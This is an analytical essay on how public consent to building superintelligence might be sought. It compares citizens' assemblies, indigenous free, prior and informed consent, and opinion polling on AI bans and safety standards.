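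### How an assembly works

An assembly of 100 people usually runs something like this:

1. The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Suppose they send 20,000 letters and 800 people reply that they would take part.
2. They draw 100 members from the 800 by a stratified lottery, which has quotas so that the members match the population in age, sex, region, education and so on. If 15% of adults are over 70, 15 of the members will be too.
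3. The members hear evidence over several weekends. People from each side of the dispute help to choose the material, and the members question the witnesses.
4. They talk it over in small groups, each with a facilitator who stops the loudest people from dominating.
5. They draft proposals and vote, often by secret ballot.

*Before the Assembly*, a guide by DemocracyNext, a group that promotes assemblies, adds that members should anonymously evaluate the process afterwards, including how varied their information was and how independent the facilitators were.

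The group's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, explains in Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz* that members chosen by lot can't be re-elected, so they have no campaign to fund and lobbyists have less influence over them. But voters can't remove them either. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and accountability is the hardest of these for an assembly to provide.

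### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised on new technologies, developed a smaller format in the late 1980s. According to *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005), the board adapted it from American conferences that began in 1977, where panels of experts assessed medical technologies. In the Danish version, lay people sat on the panel and experts appeared as witnesses.

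*The Danish Consensus Conference* describes a panel of 12 to 16 people who prepare over two weekends and then question witnesses in public. The Open University explains that the panel has more control than most assemblies because its members help frame the questions and choose the experts. The members write a joint report instead of taking a majority vote.

Panel members writing a joint report can draw distinctions that voters can't express on a ballot paper. In 1992 a Danish panel on genetic engineering in animal breeding decided that creating new pets would be "entirely unacceptable", but that using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment would be ethical. The Context Institute reports that these conclusions influenced later legislation. A similar panel on superintelligence might accept a system that did medical research and reject one that ran the courts.

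The format is poorly suited to giving consent for a whole country, though. A 1999 panel on genetically modified food had 14 members, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects. If organisers pick 14 people at random, a minority of 5% of the population has a 49% chance of having nobody on the panel. Members seeking consensus can also hide a disagreement behind wording that everyone can accept.

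### South Korea's half-built reactors

A randomly chosen body has come closest to authorising a technology in South Korea, in 2017. Moon Jae-in had campaigned for president on a promise to scrap two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. When he took office, they were almost 30% complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). His government suspended construction and promised to follow the verdict of a citizens' panel.

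The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people by phone and drew 500 from those willing to take part, with quotas for age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Participedia records that 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 voted. Each participant received a 70-page book with a chapter by each side. The order of the chapters was reversed in a random half of the copies so that neither side always came last. The panel met for three days in October.

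| | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Final survey, where members had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by almost 23 points, mainly because undecided people made up their minds. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57% already wanted to finish them, and the balance between the two sides hardly moved.

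The government accepted the result four days after its publication, and construction resumed. President Moon let the panel overrule one of his own campaign promises, which is good evidence that the panel had the power to refuse. But that power depended on the government keeping its word, and no law would have stopped Moon from ignoring a result he disliked more.

The question was also narrow. In The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question*, a reporter who had long campaigned for public involvement in science policy found it ridiculous that a government in favour of an energy transition would end up with more reactors. Yet 53% of the panel also said that South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power. Members could sensibly want fewer reactors in future without wanting to scrap two that were part-built. A panel that met after a company had spent $100 billion on a superintelligence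 would be similarly reluctant to abandon the project.

A national panel also gives few seats to people who live beside the project. Kim and Yim (2018) analysed the final survey in *Compensation to Local Residents* and were surprised by how much panel members cared about what the government owed those residents.

### GM Nation, a debate without a lottery

Britain held an open debate on genetically modified crops in the summer of 2003, before the government decided whether farmers could grow them commercially. The debate, called GM Nation?, included about 675 meetings, and almost 37,000 people returned questionnaires. About 54% of respondents said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain.

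Anyone could attend, and people who already cared about the subject were the most likely to come. A representative survey that year found that 36% of people opposed genetically modified food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. That last group was the largest, but it had barely figured in the debate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* made the same point about Shin-Kori, warning that open meetings attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings.

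The organisers had expected this problem and also ran discussion groups for 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These people started out less hostile, but as they learned more, they worried more about the risks and also saw more of the benefits.

In March 2004 the government announced that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban and approved one type of maize with conditions. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. This was consultation, because the public could give its views but had no power to refuse the crop, and whether it was grown depended on Bayer's finances.

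### Ireland's assembly and referendum

Ireland kept the final decision for the voters. Its assembly of 99 members, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to recommend making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then considered the recommendations, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban in a referendum in May 2018.

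The procedure used for abortion would also work well for a new technology. The assembly worked out what a change in the law might look like, politicians turned that into a proposal, and every voter could still vote against it.

The two results, 64% and 66.4%, were close partly by luck. The votes were on different questions, and a random sample of 99 people can easily be off by several points.

### How well 100 people can stand in for millions

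Suppose 60% of a country would agree to a proposal and the organisers pick 100 people purely at random. On average 60 of them will agree, with a standard deviation of about five. A majority needs 51, so the assembly would fail to reach one about 3% of the time.

A narrow majority is harder to detect. If 52% of the country agrees, an assembly of 100 fails to reach a majority about 38% of the time, compared with 11% for an assembly of 1,000. An assembly of 100 is therefore a decent guide to public opinion only when the majority is clear.

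A world assembly of 100 people chosen by lot would leave many countries without a member. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, so each seat has a 99.5% chance of going to someone from another country, and the chance that Canada gets no seats is about 61% (0.995^100). The assembly would need roughly 600 members to give Canada a 95% chance of at least one seat. Quotas can guarantee seats for each region, but with more than 190 countries, 100 seats are too few to give each country one.

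These figures also assume that everyone invited accepts, but in practice most people refuse. Imagine that 10,000 people are invited, of whom 6,000 oppose building superintelligence and 4,000 favour it. If 3% of the opponents and 6% of the supporters accept, the organisers will have 180 opponents and 240 supporters to choose from. A random draw from these volunteers would give the supporters about 57% of the seats, although 60% of the public disagrees with them.

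Quotas for age and region wouldn't correct this. A quota for opinion, which South Korea's organisers used, would, but only if people have an opinion on the subject before the process starts. People who distrust the government or the AI companies may be especially likely to throw the letter away. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) covers a policy brief recommending that the European Union design its assemblies around marginalised groups from the outset. That may bring in people who would like to attend but can't, but it won't bring in those who think the exercise is a sham. If a large campaign told its supporters to boycott the assembly, the result would persuade few of them.

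### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly, one attempt at a world assembly, brought together 100 people online in the autumn of 2021 to discuss the climate. According to WordDisk's *Global Assembly*, the assembly's organisers included the Danish Board of Technology, its funders included the Scottish government, and the United Nations supported it. The organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick places around the world. Local groups then found candidates in those places, and a second lottery chose the members.

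The members wrote a declaration and presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, that November. According to the Global Assembly's own summary, they then refined it and ratified the final text by majority vote on 18 December, five weeks after the conference ended. The assembly showed that strangers from around the world could agree on a text, but no government had promised to act on it.

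### Landemore and Tang's world assembly

The most ambitious proposal for AI came in September 2026, when Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, called for an independent world assembly.

Landemore and Tang wrote days after Amodei had called for AI to improve more slowly, and Altman and Musk had agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang wanted to explain why the race went on anyway. They see a race among American laboratories inside a larger race between the United States and China. The laboratories and American officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation, so ending that race would also remove the excuse for the domestic one.

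Landemore and Tang think such races are more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Many people describe them as the latter, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. All the hunters would rather have the stag, and one would go after a hare only for fear that the others are about to.

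Some made-up numbers show the difference. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to Laboratory A:

| | Laboratory B slows down | Laboratory B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Laboratory A races** | 3 | 2 |

A should slow down if it is sure that B will, because 4 is better than 3, and should race if it is sure that B will race. With these numbers, slowing down is the better bet for A whenever it thinks the chance that B will slow down is above two-thirds. So A doesn't have to be forced to slow down if it is confident enough that B will.

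Landemore and Tang say that this confidence requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a start on verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds used in the evaluations, so rival companies have little reason to trust the reports, and rival governments have even less. The assembly would be the credible witness. Members such as a nurse from Brazil or a farmer from Kenya would have no lead in AI to protect, so they would have less reason to lie about who is keeping to the agreed pace.

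The argument depends on the 3 in the table. If it were a 5, racing would always be better for A, even when B is certain to slow down. The stag hunt would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness could not help. Landemore and Tang can reply that a temporary lead might ruin the leader along with everyone else, which is a good reason to keep the number low. But a president who believes that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Trump told the UN, puts it at 5 or higher. The assembly might do more good by changing that belief than by watching the laboratories.

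A global assembly chosen by lot would have to earn the trust of the governments it was meant to reassure. If its members were chosen at random from the world's population, about 17 in every 100 would come from China and four from the United States. The US government might not accept that as neutral. The members also could not inspect an AI system themselves, so they would have to rely on evaluators, although they could insist on choosing those evaluators.

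An assembly could be very good at vouching for a slowdown and still have no power to permit superintelligence. It could give or withhold consent only if the laboratories had to stop when it refused.

Landemore's other recent plan is less independent of the companies. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, starts from the worry that there may be no time to organise a world assembly from scratch. She proposes three stages:

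1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and produce a draft statement of principles within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, changes or replaces the earlier text.

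She acknowledges that the people who answered might not be representative, that the models that summarised their answers could understate the world's moral differences, and that the final text would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The text would also be mostly about what AI is for, so people could agree on every principle in it without agreeing that anyone should build a superintelligence.

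### The assemblies on AI so far

Real assemblies on AI have had much narrower subjects. In Switzerland in 2025, 40 randomly selected residents of the French-speaking region produced 20 proposals on topics such as privacy, work and the labelling of human creations, according to EPFL's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, presented AI guidelines for local government in July 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) reports that the assembly wanted citizens to stay involved in fundamental decisions about AI. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held an assembly on technology in old age, which proposed a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026).

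Taiwan has gone furthest in turning such advice into law. Its government sent 200,000 text messages asking what to do about scam adverts that used AI to impersonate famous people. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan* records that 447 people, chosen by lottery from the volunteers, met in 44 virtual rooms. About 85% of them backed measures that included making platforms liable for victims' losses, and a law followed. Tang says that assemblies like this draw up the "social licence" for AI systems to enter Taiwan. Such a licence is close to consent, although the members were choosing rules for a technology that had already arrived.

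An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such assemblies part of international AI governance. Nobody has yet asked a randomly chosen group of citizens whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence.

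### Lafont's objection

Suppose somebody did ask one, and it said yes. Everyone else would learn from the news that they had consented. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this gets democracy badly wrong. Her argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) goes roughly as follows:

1. An assembly is worth holding only if deliberation can change its members' minds. Otherwise a poll would do.
2. Once their minds have changed, the members no longer think as the rest of the public does.
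3. If their decision is then binding, the public must live under a judgement that it doesn't share and has had no chance to work through.
4. People who have to obey a judgement for no better reason than that others reached it are deferring blindly, and they are not governing themselves.

Few people object when a jury of 12 strangers sends someone to prison, but this isn't a clear counterexample, because a jury applies a law that an elected parliament has passed. An assembly on superintelligence would have no such law to apply. Members of parliament are a better comparison, since they also change their minds after hearing evidence. However, voters have some idea of members' views when they elect them, and can vote them out if they dislike the result.

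Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery is democratic because everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. That argument is reasonable for a town that holds assemblies every year, but in a world assembly of 100, each person's chance would be about one in 80 million. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls such bodies "lossy representations" of the public. In computing, a lossy copy, such as a compressed photograph, has lost some of the original's detail.

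The public could agree in advance to accept whatever an assembly decides, and for most subjects that would probably be enough. Such an agreement is much less convincing for an irreversible decision, because people who regretted trusting the assembly could not undo what it decided.

Lafont would use assemblies to inform and provoke a wider public debate, which is roughly what Ireland did. Her objection has little force in Ireland's case because the voters decided. It also has less force against an assembly's refusal than against its approval, since the rest of the public could reconsider a refusal the next year. So a country could reasonably let an assembly keep the ban in place for a time, but require a referendum before anyone acted on an approval.

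### Who writes the question, and who has to obey the answer

Whoever pays for an assembly usually chooses its subject. In 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in democratic input to AI. Its sample questions included how AI should represent disputed views and whose persona it should adopt by default. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* calls the exercise "too anodyne", and OpenAI said that the results were not intended to be binding. OpenAI was asking how AI should behave, which assumes that somebody will build it. An assembly on how a superintelligence should behave would have the same defect, and its sponsor could still present the result as public approval.

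The Danish practice of letting the panel help write the questions is a partial remedy. An assembly on superintelligence should at least be free to answer "not at all". A single assembly may also meet too early. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, which announces one such project, asks readers to imagine a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. People might have treated its conclusions as settled for decades, although it had met before most of the evidence existed. A permanent assembly, or one that a country had to repeat every few years, would be safer.

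Governments can reject or weaken the proposals of citizens chosen by lot. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter". He rejected three of them outright, and his government weakened many others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The European Commission avoids this problem by promising less. It "welcomes" the recommendations of its own citizens' panels, as it did those of a panel on democratic resilience, and decides for itself what to do about them.

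Moon's government kept its word but Macron's mostly didn't, so a politician's promise is a weak basis for consent. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests a use that depends less on goodwill, in which an assembly sets limits before an emergency and officials must stay within them when it comes. A legislature could build on this with a law barring ministers from licensing a superintelligence until an assembly has approved the terms and voters have approved the licence. A later majority could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, after an assembly had made its views public.

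## Free, prior and informed consent as a model

Referendums, legislatures and citizens' assemblies usually decide by majority, so a small group can suffer most of the harm from a project and still lose the vote. International law protects one kind of small group, indigenous peoples, through the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Under this standard, an indigenous people should agree to a project on its land before the project begins, without coercion and with full information.

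### Where the standard comes from

In September 2007 the General Assembly of the United Nations (2007) adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. The four opponents were the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which all endorsed it later. The Declaration isn't legally binding. Six articles of the United Nations text mention consent:

| Article | Subject | What the state must do |
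|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moving a people off its land | Not relocate anyone without the people's consent |
| 11 | Cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property | Provide redress for anything taken without consent |
| 19 | Laws and official measures that may affect indigenous peoples | Consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
| 28 | Land that others took, used or damaged without consent | Provide redress, by returning the land or paying for it |
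| 29 | Hazardous materials on indigenous land | Ensure that nobody stores or dumps them there without consent |
| 32 | Projects that affect land or resources, such as mines | Consult and cooperate in good faith to obtain consent before approving them |

The older source is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, from 1989. It binds the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it, but it demands less than the newer source. Governments must consult indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Relocation normally requires consent, but it can go ahead without it after a procedure such as a public inquiry.

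### The four words

In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, explains each word of the term.

- *Free* rules out intimidation, coercion and manipulation. The people choose their own representatives, help to design the process and can walk away from it.
- *Prior* means before any decision that lets the project proceed. Talks should start while someone is still designing the project, and the people need enough time to make up their minds.
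- *Informed* means that they know the project's size, pace, purpose, possible harms and whether anyone could reverse it. The information must be accurate and in a language they understand, and they may need money for their own advice.
- *Consent* is an explicit agreement, usually in writing, that the people reach through their own institutions. They must be able to agree to each phase separately and to review their agreement later.

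Silence therefore doesn't count, and neither does a yes to a plan that somebody has already settled.

### A veto, or a duty to try

Suppose a government wants to open a mine on a people's land. It negotiates honestly for two years and improves its offer twice, and the people still say no. Some lawyers think the mine can't go ahead. Others think the government has done its duty by trying to get their consent.

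The Declaration's wording supports both readings. Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, while articles 19 and 32 require states to consult in order to obtain consent, which a state can do honestly and still be refused. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples dislikes the word "veto", but warns that a state that overrides a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and must justify itself with reasons stronger than profit or tax revenue. Its study also describes a "sliding scale", under which a people's say grows with the effect on its rights, so that a project with a significant direct impact requires consent.

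Canadian courts have recently leaned towards the weaker reading. In 2024 Canada's nuclear regulator approved a landfill for nuclear waste at Chalk River, Ontario, on land the Kebaowek First Nation regards as its traditional territory. A judge quashed the approval in 2025 because the consultation was inadequate, but held that the consent standard was a "right to a robust process" and not a veto, according to Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025).

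The Federal Court of Appeal rejected even that and restored the approval in October 2026. It ruled that the Declaration doesn't automatically prevail over Canadian law and that Parliament must resolve any conflict in consultation with indigenous peoples (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Kebaowek has since turned to the Supreme Court, according to a November news digest from First Peoples Law (2026). The Declaration's language is firmest on hazardous waste, the subject of this dispute, so its weaker articles are unlikely to fare better in Canada for now.

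For superintelligence, only the veto reading amounts to consent. A duty to try is a demanding form of consultation.

### The Saramaka and the loggers

The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname and settled in its forests. Between 1997 and 2004 the government granted at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions on their territory. Logging companies built poor bridges that blocked creeks, flooding farmland and cutting off drinking water. A district commissioner testified that he hadn't needed to consult the Saramaka because nobody had reported any sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots in the area.

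In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state could grant concessions in Saramaka territory only with three safeguards. The Saramaka had to participate effectively in the decision and receive a reasonable share of the benefits, and independent experts had to assess the environmental and social effects beforehand. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, the state also had to obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent.

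Winning the case didn't give the Saramaka much control over their forest. Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* found that Suriname was not applying the consent standard. The court could order the government to seek the Saramaka's consent, but it had no police to enforce the order.

### A balloon over Sweden

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard's Keutsch Group planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, in June 2021 as part of a project called SCoPEx. The group said the flight would only test the equipment and wouldn't release any particles.

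Kiruna lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami people. In February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in several countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be called off. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, abandoned the flight. Harvard's advisory committee had recommended waiting for public engagement that included indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. They never flew in Sweden, and the project ended in March 2024.

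It's unclear how much of this was due to the Saami Council. The Harvard Crimson reported that the corporation acted under pressure from the council, but the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled* also mentions objections from environmentalists and scientists. The council had no formal power to refuse. It got its way because a state-owned company and a university cared about their reputations, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might care less.

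The Saami Council's argument is a more useful precedent for AI than its victory. In *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the council accepted that the testing might do little or no harm to the surroundings, but objected because it saw the tests as a first step towards legitimising the technology.

### Asking towns to take nuclear waste

Canada gave communities something closer to a real veto in its search for a permanent site for its spent nuclear fuel. It used consent-based siting, in which the authorities look for a community willing to take a project. The United States, by contrast, tried to impose a repository on Nevada at Yucca Mountain. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization began looking in 2010, and 22 communities came forward. It narrowed these to two areas and promised to build only where both the town and the local First Nation were willing.

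In 2024 the township of Ignace, in north-western Ontario, agreed to the project after about 77% of participants in a local poll said yes. Members of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation then voted to let it proceed to detailed assessment, and the organisation chose the site that November. The Nation's vote did not approve construction, and the Nation kept the right to make a further decision of its own.

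In October 2026, however, the neighbouring city of Dryden resolved to ask the federal government not to fast-track the project, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026). The waste would travel through the region, but Dryden wasn't one of the hosts whose agreement the organisation had promised to get. Choosing which communities must agree therefore settles much of the outcome in advance. Ignace's agreement also came with about C$170 million over the life of the project, which is fair compensation if the town would have been content without the repository, but closer to pressure if it was desperate.

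### Applying the words to superintelligence

An American voter who hears that China will build superintelligence first unless America hurries is hardly choosing freely. The warning might be true, and a true warning isn't normally coercion, any more than a flood alert is. But Chinese citizens could hear the same warning about America. Both publics might then say yes to something that neither wants, and each government would be creating the pressure that the other cited. For consent to be free, both countries would first need to stop, with inspections to prove it, and only then ask their people. (Manipulation is a separate threat to free consent.)

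Resignation is another problem. Canadian First Nations signed agreements covering 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, but the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples notes that some signed because they believed they couldn't object to a mine they didn't want. They were getting what they could from a decision they thought others had already made. Many people may feel the same way about AI, and a poll that asked how to share the wealth from superintelligence would count their resignation as support.

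For "prior", there are at least four points at which someone could ask:

| Before the company... | What people could know by then | What a refusal could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| builds a data centre | The site, its size and its power supply | Little, since the company could train the system elsewhere |
| trains the system | The company's forecasts, and tests of weaker systems | The system's existence |
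| uses it in-house | Test results | Its use, unless it has already escaped |
| releases it | Test results and some experience of using it | Public access, but not whatever it has done in-house |

S. 4214, the American moratorium bill, would give affected communities a say at the data centre stage, when refusing achieves least. It would be better to require consent to each phase, as with the Canadian repository, starting before anyone trains a system that might be superintelligent. The Saami Council's reasoning implies that the first decision should come even earlier, because weaker systems also make the next step seem normal. But such a rule would have required public consent for the first chatbots, which the Statement on Superintelligence does not call for.

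Developers would struggle to give the public the information that the standard requires. They could describe the size of a training run, but they could not reliably say what the system would be able to do, how quickly it would change society or whether anyone could switch it off. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects partly because, as a UN expert had observed, the authorities in charge often fail to understand or foresee the changes that such projects cause. A company that argued that nobody should demand informed consent because it is impossible would be drawing nearly the opposite conclusion.

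People can agree to a risk that nobody understands, as volunteers do in the first trial of a new drug. They need to know that the doctors are uncertain and be able to leave the trial. Experts could tell the public that they don't know what a superintelligence would do, but people might not be able to opt out of the risk. Once the system exists, the requirement that people can review their consent may be impossible to meet.

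The last word, "consent", requires a body that can refuse. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had a membership list, leaders and its own way of deciding. Countries have these too, but humanity as a whole doesn't. The standard does help with one question the Statement leaves open, which is who declares the condition met. Under it, the people asked decide how to answer and who delivers the answer, so a company couldn't announce that the public had agreed.

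### Where the analogy fails

The right to free, prior and informed consent belongs to particular peoples because of their ties to their land and a history of having it taken from them. They hold the right collectively, so an individual can't exercise it alone. Someone in Manchester who opposes building superintelligence has no comparable claim, and can already vote for an MP.

The law leaves some room to extend the idea. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied it to the Saramaka although their ancestors came from Africa, and the right of self-determination behind it belongs to "all peoples" under the two main UN human rights treaties of 1966. But the court relied on the Saramaka's special relationship with their territory. Most of the world's population couldn't show such a relationship, and a superintelligence wouldn't need their land.

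The standard also has a different purpose from public buy-in. The Saramaka numbered between 25,000 and 34,000 in a country of about half a million, so if Suriname had held a referendum on logging their forest, they could have voted unanimously against it and still lost by a wide margin. Their right to consent protected them from being outvoted, whereas majority support would presumably satisfy the Statement's second condition.

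Indigenous peoples have good reason to object if campaigners extend the standard of free, prior and informed consent to everyone. If a national vote counted as this kind of consent, a government could tell an Indigenous people that they had taken part in the vote and lost. It would be safer to use the standard only to judge how well a referendum or parliament had obtained consent, and to leave the legal right with the peoples who hold it.

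### Indigenous peoples and AI

Indigenous organisations already apply the idea of consent to AI, often in relation to data and land. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis after workshops in Hawaii, argues that indigenous communities must control how others collect and use their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, criticised OpenAI in 2023 for training a speech recognition model on Māori recordings from the internet without asking Māori. In August 2026 Peskotomuhkati leaders in Canada and the United States raised concerns about a proposed underwater AI data centre, according to a digest from First Peoples Law (2026).

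Article 19 of the Declaration extends beyond data and land to any law that may affect indigenous peoples. A law permitting superintelligence surely would, so a government following the Declaration would have to seek their consent as well as the general public's. If the consent requirement gave each people a veto, permission would be even harder to get than if every country had one, because the UN counts about 5,000 indigenous peoples. If it gave them only a right to good-faith negotiation, a government could hear their objections and then go ahead.

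## How much support would be enough, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute has measured public buy-in through a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted in the weeks before the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. About 16% were "bought in" to developing superhuman AI, and 64% were not.

That sounds like a clear refusal, but it depends on what the firm meant by "bought in". In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people were bought in if they wanted the technology developed as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Anyone who would wait for confirmation that it was safe went into the same group as people who never wanted it at all. The Statement would put the question to the public only once scientists agreed about safety, when the answers might be different:

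| Answer in the 2025 survey | Share | Likely answer once scientists agree that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | No |
| Develop it only once someone has confirmed that it is safe | 34% | Perhaps yes, perhaps no for other reasons |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Unclear |
| Bought in | 16% | Yes |

If everyone outside the top row voted yes, the vote would be 66 to 30 in favor of building superintelligence. But someone who insists on proof of safety might still vote no after getting it, perhaps because they object to losing a job. If everyone waiting for proof and everyone in the ambiguous group voted no, the vote would be 80 to 16 against.

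People can want proof of safety without wanting a public vote. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that when people were asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind. The survey is therefore better evidence of support for the Statement's scientific condition than for its public one.

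### The alternative on offer

The AI Policy Institute, an American research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people had chosen to join. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between policies two at a time:

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation | 14% |
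| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% for standards, 21% for a ban | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% for a ban, 17% for no regulation | 20% |

The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose it, and an AI company that 21% did. These figures are consistent because most voters liked mandatory standards best but preferred a ban to nothing. Mandatory standards were the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote.

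The same pattern held for local data centres. Respondents preferred a ban to unregulated data centres by 57% to 21%, but preferred data centres with safety rules and help for workers to a ban by 47% to 38%.

The options offered to voters matter in any vote on lifting a ban. Voters who would reject an unregulated superintelligence might accept one under strict licensing, so a government that asked only about the first would learn little about support for the second. It could hold a referendum with three options, as Sweden did on nuclear power, but it would need a rule for what happened if none won a majority.

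Polling in Britain also suggests that people support safety rules more readily than bans. In a January 2025 YouGov survey for ControlAI, 87% of British adults wanted a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans.

### Soft opinions

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people what they thought of the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although there was no such act. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked.

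In the 2025 survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. The same group most favored slow, heavily regulated development, which must have had at least as much support. Together the two come to more than 100%, so some people supported both, perhaps because they were agreeing with whatever they read.

People tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of a similar group agreed with the opposite statement. This tendency is a reason for caution about the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The figure would probably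 have been lower if the question had offered an attractive alternative, though it seems very unlikely that it would have fallen below half.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, tested how much wording affected support for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. YouGov had asked Americans about the pause in April and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version the same month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both polls, but if "strong" support had meant 55%, the pause would have reached that threshold only with YouGov's wording.

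Opinion also seems to have changed since the first surveys. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and 42% took neither side or didn't know. In 2025, 57% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought that AI as good as skilled human experts should either never be developed (17%) or not be developed until someone had proved it safe and controllable (40%).

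The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and Dafoe didn't offer the option of waiting for proof. A cautious respondent in 2018 might have chosen any of their answers. But opinion is probably no longer evenly split, as it was in 2018. The public has since had years of experience with chatbots, and the AI Policy Institute found in 2026 that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18% were more excited.

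A government can use polls to judge whether a vote is worth holding, but they are a poor substitute for the vote, partly because wording easily changes the answers and partly because respondents know that nothing will happen if they say no.

### Setting the threshold

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau offered two rules for deciding how large a majority should be required. The graver the decision, the closer the vote should be to unanimous, and the more urgent the decision, the smaller the majority needed. Building superintelligence is a grave decision, and anyone who fears that China will build it first also thinks it urgent. A ban that every country obeyed would remove most of that urgency, although people would still die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. So the case for a high threshold is good if the ban is international, and weaker if a single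 country is holding back while others race.

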